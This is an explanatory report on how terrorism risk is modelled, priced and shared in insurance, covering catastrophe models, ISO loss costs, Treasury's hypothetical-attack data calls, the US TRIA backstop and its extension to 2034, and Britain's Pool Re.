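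Displacement is total here because the towers are identical and the attackers can see the barriers. If a successful attack on B would cause only $600 million of damage, attackers who want the largest expected damage would always choose A if it had no barriers. Barriers at A would still send them to B, but would cut the total expected loss from $80 million to $48 million. Protection that attackers can't see, such as plainclothes guards, wouldn't divert them.

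Displacement can also lead owners to spend too much. Suppose barriers cost $30 million a year per tower. If B has none, A's owner can spend $30 million to avoid a $40 million expected loss. If B has them, A's owner has even more reason to buy them, because A would otherwise attract every attack. Both owners therefore buy barriers, and each bears $50 million a year in costs and expected losses, compared with $40 million if neither did.

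In *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (2002, final version 2005), Lakdawalla and Zanjani explain why governments subsidise terrorism insurance. Protecting one target can push attackers towards another, and owners with cheap cover have less reason to buy such protection. Economists normally count this effect, known as moral hazard, as a drawback of insurance, but here some of it is useful. Lakdawalla and Zanjani add that visible precautions can harm national prestige if they look like giving in to terrorists.

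The argument applies only to protection that displaces attacks and costs more than it saves overall. If the barriers cost $10 million per tower, both owners would be better off with them, and a subsidy that discouraged building them would do harm. Cheap insurance may also discourage owners from improving sprinklers and staircases, which save lives without sending attackers elsewhere.

Target choice also affects accumulation. Mooney (2002), in *Insurers Can Recalculate Terrorism Risk*, suggested that losses at different targets may be negatively correlated, because terrorists who strike one building are not striking another. An insurer with many scattered towers would then have steadier results than the risk to each tower suggests. Mooney, an economist at Guy Carpenter, acknowledged that the September 11 hijackers had hit both New York and Washington, but said the negative correlation might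 begin at the third or fourth building. Insurers also have to get estimates from experts of how many places terrorists can hit at once.

### Foiled plots and changing threat levels

Woo points out in *Paris in the Winter* (2015) that governments can make terrorist attacks rarer, whereas earthquake frequency is largely outside human control. His 2002 paper illustrates this with two states of security, relaxed and strict. When security is relaxed, large attacks succeed at some average rate. A successful attack makes governments tighten security, and in the simplest version no large attack succeeds until security is relaxed again. The average time between successful large attacks is then the average wait for one under relaxed security plus the average time that strict security lasts.

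If each of these is two years, a large attack succeeds every four years on average. If governments stay vigilant for four years instead of two, the average gap grows to six years. RMS's 2004 outlooks made a similar adjustment within a single year, using a factor (0.5 in the standard version) to reflect how tighter security after one attack makes another harder.

Some evidence points the other way. *Danger Zone* describes research on Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand that used a model in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of more. Both patterns can exist, because Woo's argument is about rare, spectacular attacks rather than frequent small ones. A study of Israel found that a long quiet period meant lower risk for most places but higher risk for important ones, such as regional and national capitals. An insurer that cut its prices in a capital after several quiet years could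 be charging too little.

Because few large attacks have succeeded, modellers also study failed plots. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* counts 30 major plots in the United States that led to convictions in the decade after September 11. Modellers can learn from such plots what terrorists wanted to attack and how the authorities caught them. The plots also suggest that ambitious plans fail more often because they need more people, as PropertyCasualty360's *Lone Wolf Attacks Pose Biggest Terror Threat for Western Societies, Underwriters* (2011) argues. If each participant independently had a 10% chance of giving the plot away, a plot involving three people would have a 73% chance of staying secret, and one involving 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, would have only a 14% chance.

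Foiled plots are ambiguous evidence, though, because thirty convictions could mean either that many people were trying to attack or that the police were unusually good at finding them. Some of the plotters might never have managed an attack, and the count leaves out people who gave up before anyone noticed them.

RMS has both raised and lowered its estimates of terrorism risk as the evidence changed. In September 2005 it raised its estimate for the United States, with biological attacks making up a growing share of the danger from unconventional weapons. In 2014, after reviewing a decade of attacks and plots, it lowered its estimates of how often large attacks would occur in Britain, Canada, Denmark, Ireland and Italy. RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) links the decline to better-funded and more sophisticated intelligence agencies. Woo told Hann (2013) that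 terrorism cover had become "insurance against the security services having a bad day". Insurers cannot inspect those services, and a cut in the services' budgets could raise the risk on every policy at once.

### Estimates for American cities

RAND used the RMS model to estimate losses in 47 urban areas that received federal security grants in 2004. These are some of its estimates of expected deaths per year:

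| Urban area | Reduced outlook | Standard outlook | Enhanced outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 221 | 304 | 401 |
| Chicago | 38 | 54 | 73 |
| Washington | 16 | 29 | 48 |
| San Francisco | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| Los Angeles-Long Beach | 7 | 17 | 31 |
| Jersey City | 0.004 | 2 | 5 |

New York accounted for 58% of expected losses on average across the three outlooks. Its estimate less than doubles between the lowest outlook and the highest, while Jersey City's rises more than a thousandfold. This is probably because the reduced outlook leaves out unconventional weapons and groups other than al-Qaeda, which together account for nearly all of Jersey City's modelled deaths. An insurer with many policies in Jersey City would have had little use for an average of the three outlooks.

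RAND chose a single share of national risk for each city by minimizing the squared underestimates across the outlooks. It ignored overestimates because it considered underestimating a city's danger worse. This raised New York's share to 67%.

RAND then tested how accurate such estimates would be if the RMS figures were wrong. In one set of 5,000 simulations, where each city's true risk could be up to ten times higher or lower than RMS had estimated, New York's share of the total ranged from 2.8% to 96.1%. RAND also tried a much cruder measure, a city's population multiplied by its population density, and its errors were closer to those of the model-based estimate than to those of random guesses. Much of the ranking of cities therefore seems to reflect population and density, which are available from public census data.

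RAND tested the two measures against simulated risks rather than real attacks. It generated the "true" risks by varying the RMS estimates, which favoured the model-based measure. RAND recognised this and ran a second test that varied the population measure instead. When the errors were large, the two measures did about equally well. RMS also had an interest in the results, since it sponsored the RAND centre that published the work and helped to review it.

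### How far anyone can check the models

The engineering is the easiest part to check, because researchers can set off explosives and measure the damage. The choice of target is harder to check. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) treats the London bombings of July 2005 as validation of the company's model, which holds that terrorists follow the path of least resistance, because the attackers struck the lightly defended transport system. But most places in a city are lightly defended, so even attackers who chose at random would usually hit one. A stronger test would compare many attacks with probabilities that RMS had published beforehand.

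Attack frequency is the least reliable part of these models because large attacks are so rare. Woo (2005) told Congress in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* that terrorism risk analysis was still in its early stages compared with seismology and meteorology. RMS wrote in its own review, ten years after September 11, that its game-theory engine had helped to shape how clients think about terrorism risk, but that influence does not show that the model is accurate.

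We can roughly check the RMS estimates against the ten years from 2004 to 2013, when no terrorist attack in the United States reached the RMS thresholds for deaths, injuries or economic losses. If the chance of a large attack had been 45% every year, as in the standard outlook for 2004, the probability of a decade without one would have been about 1 in 400. At 33% a year, it would have been about 1 in 55. The 2004 figures were therefore probably too high for the decade, although RMS meant them for a single year, and security may have improved afterwards.

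A decade without an attack is much weaker evidence about lower frequencies. Such a decade would occur 35% of the time if the yearly chance of an attack were 10%, and 82% of the time if it were 2%. Ten years of data can't reliably distinguish these two rates, yet the expected loss on every policy is five times as high at 10% as at 2%.

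## How terrorism cover is priced when attack frequency is unknown

Underwriters, who decide what an insurer covers and at what price, have to price terrorism cover without a reliable estimate of how often attacks will happen. They manage mostly by limiting how much the insurer could lose, which they can estimate, and by charging extra because the frequency is uncertain.

### Limiting the loss before setting the price

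*TRIA and Beyond* (Doherty, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2005), a Wharton School study, describes how insurers managed their exposure with fixed scenarios because they had little confidence in estimated probabilities. The typical scenario was a truck bomb of two to five tons in a large city.

Suppose an insurer has a $2 billion surplus of assets over liabilities and won't risk more than 10% of it, or $200 million, on one attack. It already covers several buildings around a landmark tower, and a five-ton bomb there would cost it $150 million. The owner of a neighbouring building then asks for $250 million of cover. The same bomb would do $100 million of damage to that building, which would raise the insurer's probable maximum loss to $250 million. The insurer doesn't need to know how likely the bomb is to decide how much cover to offer. It can refuse, or it can offer a limit of $50 million, which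 keeps the total at $200 million.

Insurers would have reached their exposure limits first in big cities, which helps explain why owners of large buildings there had the most trouble finding cover in 2002. But the method depends on the attack scenario the insurer assumes. If its policies around the tower have limits totalling $600 million, a larger attack could cost it three times what it planned for.

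An owner who installs barriers may not get more cover. Doherty and colleagues asked several of the largest insurers whether requiring protective measures would change the limits they offered if the federal backstop expired, and all said no. One explained that such measures wouldn't reduce the damage from the kind of attack that could seriously hurt the insurer.

State workers' compensation laws don't let insurers exclude terrorism or cap the total they pay for one attack, so an underwriter worried about a crowded office tower can only turn away employers based there.

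### Why the price depends so much on capital

Once the insurer has fixed a limit, it needs a premium. Doherty and colleagues give a simple formula:

*P* = *pL* + *cS*

*p* is the yearly probability of the loss, *L* is its size, *S* is the extra capital the insurer holds against it, and *c* is the yearly cost of holding each dollar of that capital. Here *c* includes only the extra corporate tax on the investments that make up the capital, and is set at 2% for illustration. The table shows the resulting premiums as a share of the cover.

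| Yearly chance of loss | Capital equal to a quarter of the loss | Capital equal to the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

If the insurer holds capital equal to the whole loss, raising the chance of an attack tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, raises the premium by only 43%. An insurer that assumed 0.1% when the truth was 1% would still collect about twice its expected loss, but not enough to cover the cost of its capital too. It could charge much less if it held less capital, which it may be able to do if its policies cover several cities that terrorists are unlikely to hit in the same year.

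So an underwriter who is confident that attacks are rare can set a tolerable price without knowing exactly how rare.

### What underwriters charge for vague odds

Underwriters also add an ambiguity load, an extra charge for not knowing the probability. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, measured this load by asking insurance professionals to price invented risks. Each risk came in two versions with the same best estimate of its probability, but experts all agreed on the probability in one version and disagreed widely in the other.

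One survey went to actuaries, and 463 of the 1,165 who received it sent valid replies. Some of them priced a warranty covering a $100 repair to a computer, with 100,000 computers under warranty. The failures were either independent or perfectly correlated, so that every computer failed or none did. Converted into multiples of the expected loss, the median premiums were:

| Chance of failure | Independent, odds known | Independent, odds vague | Correlated, odds known | Correlated, odds vague |
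|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Some extra charge for vague odds makes sense when failures are independent, because a mistaken estimate would be wrong for all 100,000 warranties at once. It is harder to justify when failures are correlated. With a best estimate of 1%, the insurer then faces a 1% chance of paying for every computer, whether or not the experts agree. An insurer that cared only about the size and likelihood of its losses would charge the same whether the odds were precise or vague, but the actuaries asked for about nine times as much when they were vague. Terrorism cover combines vague odds with correlated losses. The actuaries' figures are rough because only 14 to 22 of them priced each case.

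Underwriters reacted less strongly to a single large risk. Kunreuther and colleagues approached 190 companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. One question described an underground tank with a 1% chance of leaking and causing $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $10,000. On average, underwriters wanted $17,500 when the probability and the damage were both certain, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and $32,300 when the size of the damage was uncertain too. Disagreement about the probability alone added 54% to the price for the tank and for an unnamed peril, but only 19% for an earthquake.

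These loads can compound within a company. One actuary in the study multiplied an expected loss of $35,000 by a "confidence factor" of 1.25 to reach $43,750. If an underwriter mistook that for the unadjusted expected loss and added another 54%, the price would be nearly double the original $35,000. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries tell underwriters about any adjustments they have already made.

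Reinsurers also charged more when the odds were vague, but only 123 of the 1,390 people surveyed gave usable replies, so the researchers interviewed some reinsurance underwriters as well. In the preliminary results, these underwriters would usually raise the price if experts disagreed, and tended to refuse cover at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact.

Terrorism involves both problems, because experts disagree about the risk and it also depends on classified government activities, about which insurers may know little (Society of Actuaries, 2017). The interviews are therefore consistent with reinsurers' withdrawal after September 2001. But nobody in these studies had money at stake, and in a real market a competitor that charged less for ambiguity could win the business.

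### How regulators cut the first city rates

Many insurers start from figures published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafted the 2001 terrorism exclusion. ISO calculates loss costs, the part of a premium that pays claims, and each insurer adds its own expenses and profit. At the end of 2002, ISO proposed terrorism loss costs for three tiers of locations, using estimates from AIR Worldwide, a modelling company it owned. Parts of Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Washington were in the top tier, at about $0.10 a year for every $100 of property. The second tier included Boston, Houston, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Seattle, and nearly everywhere else was in the third.

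At $0.10 per $100, the premiums would pay for the total loss of every insured building once in 1,000 years. The implied risk was somewhat higher, because ISO had reduced AIR's figures to allow for the federal backstop, according to Insurance Journal's *Experts Report Commercial Property Terrorism Modeling Getting Better* (2005).

FEMA, the American disaster agency, notes that terrorism rates are hard to set and to defend without a loss record. *Regulator Slams ISO Over Terror Projections* (Brostoff, 2003) reports a challenge to ISO's rates. Larry Mirel, the insurance commissioner of Washington, D.C., called the data "highly speculative" and objected that ISO considered businesses in the city twice as likely to be attacked as those just across the border in Maryland and Virginia.

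New York's insurance superintendent, Gregory Serio, wanted rates based on actual losses. *ISO Terror Risk Analysis Scored* (Hays, 2003) quotes him telling state legislators, "We don't allow modeling in New York." But the 2001 attacks were nearly the only large terrorism losses in the state's record.

The insurer AIG also criticized the proposal. Its chief American underwriter told Hays that the model gave every commercial building in New York City's five boroughs the same rate and treated the threat as static, even though terrorists would move on from targets that looked difficult.

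ISO reached an agreement with both regulators in February 2003. *ISO Agrees On Rates For N.Y.C And D.C* (Hays, 2003) gives the new loss costs. The loss cost in the original top tier was about $1,000 per $1 million.

| Area | Yearly loss cost per $1 million of cover |
|---|---|
| Manhattan below 59th Street and downtown Washington, non-residential | $300 |
| Rest of New York City and of Washington | $180 |
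| Areas further from Washington | $50 |
| Rest of New York State | $10 |

The agreement made prices reflect location better, since buyers in the Bronx no longer paid the same as those in the financial district. It also lowered prices, for reasons that had less to do with risk. Doherty and colleagues report that some regulators had told ISO its figures would drive businesses out of their cities. New York capped any increase at 25%, according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Dept., ISO Finalize Terrorism Loss Costs* (2003). The modellers thought the new figures were too low, though they had no loss record to prove it. All 50 states eventually approved the ISO loss costs.

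An insurer that thinks a regulated price is too low can sell less cover. Customers may then have to buy from a "surplus lines" insurer, which is exempt from most price regulation. Holding down the price can therefore make cover scarcer in the places where regulators most want it to be affordable.

ISO revised its loss costs in late 2004. AIR's estimate of the average yearly loss had fallen by about 20%, but ISO still asked for increases in the highest-risk areas because regulators had sharply cut its earlier figures there. It also raised loss costs in many suburbs because AIR now modelled in more detail how far the effects of a chemical, biological or nuclear attack could spread. Regulators in 45 jurisdictions had approved the revisions by April 2005.

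### What terrorism cover costs now

Most American businesses with terrorism cover have it as part of a wider policy. In 2025 this embedded cover cost an average of $27 per $1 million of policy limits, according to the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office. Standalone policies with federal support, which cover only terrorism, cost $554 per $1 million. Buyers of standalone cover are mostly organisations that insurers consider more likely targets. Even so, they pay far less than the $7,500 to $20,000 per $1 million in quotes that the Government Accountability Office collected in 2002, when there was no federal backstop.

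Where insurers charged for embedded terrorism cover in 2023 to 2025, the charge was 2.3% to 2.8% of the policy's total premium. Policies accounting for about 31% of premium include the cover at no extra charge. In much of the country the charge would hardly be worth collecting. ISO's lowest rate in 2003 applied to 95% of the country, according to a news report carried by OODA Loop, and at that rate the loss cost for a $1 million building was $10 a year.

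Terrorism cover's share of the workers' compensation premium varies widely by location. Where insurers charged for the cover in 2025, it made up 19% of the premium in Washington, D.C., and 0.3% in Vermont.

The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. This is between 1% and 2% of all premiums in the types of insurance that the federal program covers. The $64.1 billion excludes another $13.1 billion earned by captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

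### How often a loss like 2001's would have to happen

Premiums of $64.1 billion over 23 years average about $2.8 billion a year. The 2001 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. If insurers bore the whole loss and used all premiums to pay claims, they would break even with one such loss every 21 years.

That figure needs several adjustments. The table's assumptions are illustrative. Expenses take 30% of premiums, the government pays a third of the loss, and insurers hold capital equal to their share of the loss, at a cost of 2% a year. The assumptions in each row also apply to the rows below it.

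| Assumption added | Left for claims each year | Insurers' share of the loss | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.8 billion | $59 billion | Once in 21 years |
| Expenses take 30% of premiums | $2.0 billion | $59 billion | Once in 30 years |
| Government pays a third | $2.0 billion | $39 billion | Once in 20 years |
| Capital costs 2% a year | $1.2 billion | $39 billion | Once in 34 years |

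Other adjustments are harder to quantify. The $64.1 billion is the sum of premiums in each year's dollars, and a dollar was worth much more in 2003 than in 2024. Adjusting for inflation would raise the total, so insurers could afford more frequent losses. But the premiums also have to pay for smaller attacks and for any worse than those of 2001.

A repeat of the 2001 attacks might cost insurers less than $59 billion. Almost all commercial policies covered terrorism in 2001, but in 2025 only 41% of property cover, measured by policy limits, included it.

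A repeat of the 2001 terrorism loss would consume 92% of the premiums insurers have earned from terrorism cover since 2003. Their terrorism business can look very profitable because they have had no comparable loss since 2001. If the yearly chance of such a loss were 1 in 21, insurers would still have a 33% chance of going 23 years without one. If it were 1 in 10, they would still have a 9% chance, even though premiums would have been less than half of what they needed for claims alone.

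Insurers also do not hold the $64.1 billion in a fund for the next attack, given the tax and accounting obstacles that Jaffee and Russell describe. They would have to pay a large claim mostly from the capital that backs all their other policies.

### Treasury's annual invented attack

Since 2017, Treasury has asked insurers each year what one hypothetical attack would cost them, as part of a data call that also collects figures on prices, policies and reinsurance. Treasury specifies the attack's location, the deaths and injuries, and the extent of the damage. Each insurer calculates the claims on its current policies and how the total would be split among itself, its reinsurers and the government.

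Insurers must answer U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), except small insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premium. Other small insurers do not have to answer the questions about a hypothetical attack. ISO collects the answers and gives Treasury anonymous totals.

The exercise leaves out the attack's probability, as underwriters' truck-bomb scenarios do, but it covers most of the market at once, so it can reveal accumulation that no single insurer would see.

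The insurance market Lloyd's of London has studied its own disaster scenarios for decades. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who propose a similar data call for AI catastrophes, report that 57 firms took part in the 2023 Lloyd's exercises. They cite estimates of more than 700 participants in Treasury's 2017 data call, and argue that the wider participation makes its results more reliable. Wider participation makes the total more complete, but the results will still be wrong if insurers share the same mistaken assumptions.

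In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane loaded with fuel and explode it over several data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware to attack a large cloud provider, whose service returns within 168 hours. Insurers estimated the total loss at about $14.6 billion, with about $12.9 billion from cyber losses and about $1.6 billion from property damage and injuries to workers. The table shows who would pay, in billions of dollars.

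| Who pays | Foreign surplus lines insurers | Captives | Larger domestic insurers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers themselves | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Reinsurers | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Government | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Total | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 14.6 |

Captives collect 5% of the program's premiums but would receive 46% of the government's payments, largely because federal rules give them low deductibles. The government would later recover the money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

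The estimated cost depends heavily on the scenario. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, would have cost about $1.5 billion, while Carpenter and colleagues mention an earlier one involving nuclear power plants that would have cost more than $240 billion. The Ashburn figure also depends on the cloud provider recovering quickly.

Treasury has left liability losses out of the invented attack every year except 2020. The Federal Insurance Office says the liability claims that would follow an attack by a third party are too difficult to project. ISO faced a similar problem in 2002, when it planned to use modelled loss costs for property but simple percentage surcharges for general liability, according to Insurance Journal's *ISO Develops New Commercial Policy Forms, Rating Information for Terror Backstop Law* (2002).

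In the Ashburn scenario, customers who lost a week of business might sue the cloud provider for poor security. The $14.6 billion includes nothing for those liability claims, which could be large. The Federal Insurance Office cites an estimate that liability claims made up 12% of the insured losses from the 2001 attacks, about half the share in Hubbard and Deal's breakdown. Insurers also charge for liability risk every year. In 2025, liability cover brought in about $1.3 billion of the $3.6 billion that domestic insurers earned from terrorism premiums, although some of that may come from cyber policies.

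## How the American and British terrorism backstops share losses

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 gives American insurers federal reinsurance for terrorism without charging them in advance. If the government pays, it recovers some or all of the money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance. Pool Re, the British scheme set up in 1993, collects yearly premiums to build a fund before an attack.

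### The duty to offer cover

In return for the federal reinsurance, insurers must offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and casualty policy. The terms, amounts and limits can't differ materially from those of the policy's other cover, so an insurer that offers $50 million of fire cover on a warehouse must also offer $50 million of terrorism cover. The Act doesn't set the price, but state regulators may restrict it. Customers can refuse the cover and then negotiate something narrower, such as a lower limit.

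The duty does not override exclusions that apply regardless of cause. An insurer whose policy excludes radioactive contamination from an accident may also exclude it from an attack.

According to the Federal Insurance Office, 75% of eligible policies include some terrorism insurance, excluding workers' compensation, where state law makes the cover compulsory. Measured by premium, the share in 2025 was 70% in West Virginia and Maine, 58% in New York and 40% in Florida. Businesses in New York, the most likely target, are therefore less inclined to buy the cover than those in West Virginia and Maine, which are among the least likely. Price is a plausible reason, since a firm in rural Maine pays almost nothing for it.

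### What counts as terrorism

The American government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and generally must cause damage inside the United States. The people behind it must be trying to coerce the population or to influence the government by coercion. Until 2007 they also had to be acting for a foreign person or interest, which excluded purely domestic terrorism.

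The Secretary cannot certify an act that causes less than $5 million in property and casualty losses. Treasury counts losses that policyholders bear themselves because of deductibles and exclusions toward this minimum, since the aim is to measure the size of the event. Acts in a war that Congress has declared don't qualify either, except for workers' compensation claims.

No Secretary has certified an act of terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, but the insured losses in eligible types of policy were apparently below $5 million. The loss-sharing rules have therefore never been used, and nobody knows how long a Secretary would take to decide a hard case.

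Certification can hurt some policyholders. Many businesses that refuse terrorism cover have policies that exclude only certified acts. If a bomb damages a restaurant with such a policy, the owner can claim for the damage unless the Secretary certifies the attack. Certification would spare the restaurant's insurer from paying this claim and could let it collect federal money for other claims.

### How an insurer and the government split a loss

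After certification, federal payments begin only if the insurance industry's total losses from certified acts in that calendar year exceed $200 million. This threshold is the program trigger. Each insurer also has its own deductible, equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the eligible types of insurance in the previous year. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%. For a loss *L* and eligible premiums *E*, the government pays

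0.8 × max(0, *L* − 0.2*E*)

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and an attack costs it $700 million. Its deductible is $200 million. Of the remaining $500 million, the government pays $400 million and the insurer $100 million, so the insurer bears $300 million in all.

The split depends heavily on the insurer's size, because the deductible is a share of premiums. The table applies the same $700 million loss to four insurers.

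| Eligible premiums last year | Deductible | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | $140.8 million | $559.2 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| $3 billion | $600 million | $620 million | $80 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $700 million | $0 |

The $5 million insurer resembles some company-owned captives. In Treasury's 2025 scenario of an attack in Newark, captives would have received $276 million of the $281 million in federal payments. The larger domestic insurers would have received nothing, because their losses would not have exceeded their deductibles.

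Small insurers can have the opposite problem with the trigger. Suppose an attack costs $150 million and falls entirely on one insurer with $50 million in eligible premiums. Its deductible is $10 million, but it has to pay the whole loss because the industry total is below $200 million. If the attack had cost $210 million, the government would have paid $160 million and the insurer only $50 million. An insurer in this position needs private reinsurance for attacks that could ruin it but are too small to activate the program.

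Private reinsurers can cover both the deductible and the insurer's 20% share above it. In 2025, about 80% of the terrorism reinsurance that insurers bought, measured by limits, applied above the deductible. Excluding captives, which buy a lot of reinsurance and have tiny deductibles, the figure was 69%.

The Act also caps combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing for losses above the cap, and the Treasury Secretary decides how to divide the available money. If insured losses came to $150 billion, policyholders would collect about two-thirds of their insured losses on average. Congress has not changed the cap since 2002, and inflation has reduced its value by more than 40%.

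### Who repays the government

The government recovers its money through a surcharge that insurers add to commercial policies and pass on to the Treasury. Every policyholder in the eligible types of insurance pays it, including those who declined terrorism cover and those whose insurers received no federal money.

If the $700 million loss were the only one that year, Treasury would have to collect 140% of its $400 million payment, or $560 million. Eligible premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so a one-year surcharge of about 0.17% would raise that amount. A business that paid $100,000 for its insurance would owe about $171.

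For larger attacks, the amount that Treasury must recover depends on the industry's retention amount, which Treasury recalculates each year as the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. For 2026 it is $58.7 billion. If *R* is this amount, *T* is the total insured loss and *I* is the part that insurers bear, Treasury must collect

1.4 × max(0, min(*R*, *T*) − *I*)

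Treasury may recover the rest of its payments but doesn't have to. In deciding, the Secretary considers the cost to taxpayers, economic conditions and whether businesses can afford the surcharge. The table shows how this works for four losses. The split between insurers and the government in the last three rows is illustrative, since the actual split would depend on which companies had insured the damaged property.

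| Insured loss | Insurers bear | Government pays | Treasury must collect | Further amount Treasury may recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.56 billion | $0 |
| $30 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion | $16.8 billion | $0 |
| $80 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | $26.2 billion | $21.3 billion |
| $100 billion | $62 billion | $38 billion | $0 | $38 billion |

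For attacks below the retention amount, the federal payment is therefore a loan to insurers that commercial policyholders repay with 40% added. Taxpayers bear a permanent cost only if an attack is very large and the Secretary decides not to recover the full payment. In the Ashburn scenario, Treasury would pay $4.8 billion and collect about $6.8 billion, or 2.1% of a year's eligible premiums.

The surcharge moves money from low-risk places to high-risk ones. If an attack damaged a Manhattan tower, a dental practice in Vermont that had declined terrorism cover would pay the same percentage of its premium towards the damage as the owner of the tower next door.

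### How the terms have tightened

Congress meant the program to last three years but has extended it four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, usually shifting more of the loss to insurers. The last column of the table applies each year's terms to the insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and a $700 million loss.

| Year | Trigger | Deductible | Federal share | Industry retention | Mandatory recovery | Insurer's part of a $700 million loss |
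|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | None | 7% | 90% | $10 billion | 100% | $133 million |
| 2006 | $50 million | 17.5% | 90% | $25 billion | 100% | $227.5 million |
| 2008 | $100 million | 20% | 85% | $27.5 billion | 133% | $275 million |
| 2020 | $200 million | 20% | 80% | About $41 billion | 140% | $300 million |
| 2026 | $200 million | 20% | 80% | $58.7 billion | 140% | $300 million |

The 2005 extension also removed several types of insurance from the program, including commercial car insurance and professional liability.

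Insurers' exposure grows even when Congress doesn't change the terms, because deductibles rise with premiums. Eligible premiums grew from $291 billion in 2023 to $327 billion in 2025, which raised the industry's combined deductible from about $58 billion to $65 billion. The 2025 figure is more than the $59 billion, in 2024 dollars, that the September 11 attacks cost insurers. The government would probably still pay part of a similar loss, because an attack on one city would leave some insurers with losses well above their deductibles while others lost little.

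### The extension to 2034

The program would expire at the end of 2027 under the 2019 law, but insurers wanted an extension well before then. A one-year policy that begins in July 2027 runs until the middle of 2028, so an insurer selling one has to decide how to handle the months after the program expires. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association told Treasury that its members would begin excluding terrorism from policies starting after January 1, 2027.

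In June 2026, the House passed a bill extending the program to the end of 2034. The bill kept the loss-sharing terms but changed the certification process and tightened its deadlines (Recamara, 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28, extending the program to the same date with no other changes.

On December 8 the House passed the Senate's version by 379 votes to 23, according to the voting record in LegiList's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill then needed only the President's signature. Accepting the Senate's version meant dropping the new certification deadlines, so insurers could still wait a long time after an attack to learn whether the government will share the loss.

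### Britain's Pool Re

In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army bombed the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district, causing hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. Reinsurers then excluded terrorism when contracts came up for renewal, much as they would in America nine years later. In 1993 the insurance industry set up a new reinsurer, Pool Re, which the British government agreed to back. Pool Re is a mutual, owned by the insurers who buy its cover.

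Insurers do not have to join the British pool, but members must offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who asks for it. Under the original rules, a business that wanted the cover had to buy it for all its properties in Britain. Otherwise, a retailer could have insured its London flagship and left out its shops in small towns, and the pool would have filled with the most exposed buildings.

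Pool Re's members bear a fixed amount of loss themselves. Pool Re pays losses above that amount from its fund, which has grown to roughly £7 billion. It also buys private reinsurance, which applies once Pool Re has paid the first part of the loss. Artemis has reported a renewal of this cover at £2.75 billion. If a loss exhausted both the reinsurance and the fund, the British Treasury would supply the rest without limit, and Pool Re would repay it from later premiums.

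Suppose an attack costs Pool Re £5 billion after its members have paid their part. Private reinsurers would pay £2.75 billion and the fund would cover the other £2.25 billion, so the Treasury would pay nothing. A £15 billion loss would use up both the reinsurance and the fund, and require about £5 billion of public money.

Pool Re pays for the Treasury's guarantee every year, whether or not there is an attack. A 2015 agreement set the fee at half of Pool Re's premium income plus a quarter of any surplus. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims since 1993, including those from the 1993 Bishopsgate bombing in London and the 1996 Manchester bombing, without ever calling on the guarantee.

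Pool Re's cover has widened as attacks have changed. It originally covered fire and explosion, and after September 2001 it added other causes of damage, including chemical and nuclear contamination. In 2017 attackers killed eight people at London Bridge and Borough Market, and police closed the area for days. Many traders lost income but had no physical damage, so their terrorism cover did not pay. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let Pool Re reinsure such losses.

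In 2025 Pool Re also changed how it sells reinsurance. Members used to pass on their terrorism policies at rates that Pool Re set. They now buy excess-of-loss cover for their terrorism business as a whole, which gives them more freedom to set their own prices and more reason to monitor how much exposure they accumulate.

### Paying before or after an attack

Advance payment gives insurers and their customers a price to respond to while they can still reduce the loss. It also makes the people who want the protection pay for it, whereas the American surcharge also falls on businesses that turned it down. But someone has to set the price without a reliable estimate of how often attacks will happen, and too high a price will drive businesses away. When GAO examined the idea of an advance federal charge in *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017), industry representatives warned that it could raise premiums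 and reduce the number of buyers.

A fund also takes decades to become useful against a very large attack. If the American government had charged a tenth of the $64.1 billion that insurers earned in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, it would have collected $6.4 billion, before interest. That would cover the $4.8 billion federal payment in the Ashburn scenario, but only a sixth of a $38 billion payment. The American government can borrow the full amount when it needs it, so charging in advance would barely improve its ability to pay. Advance charges have more effect on who bears the cost and how much care those parties take before an attack.

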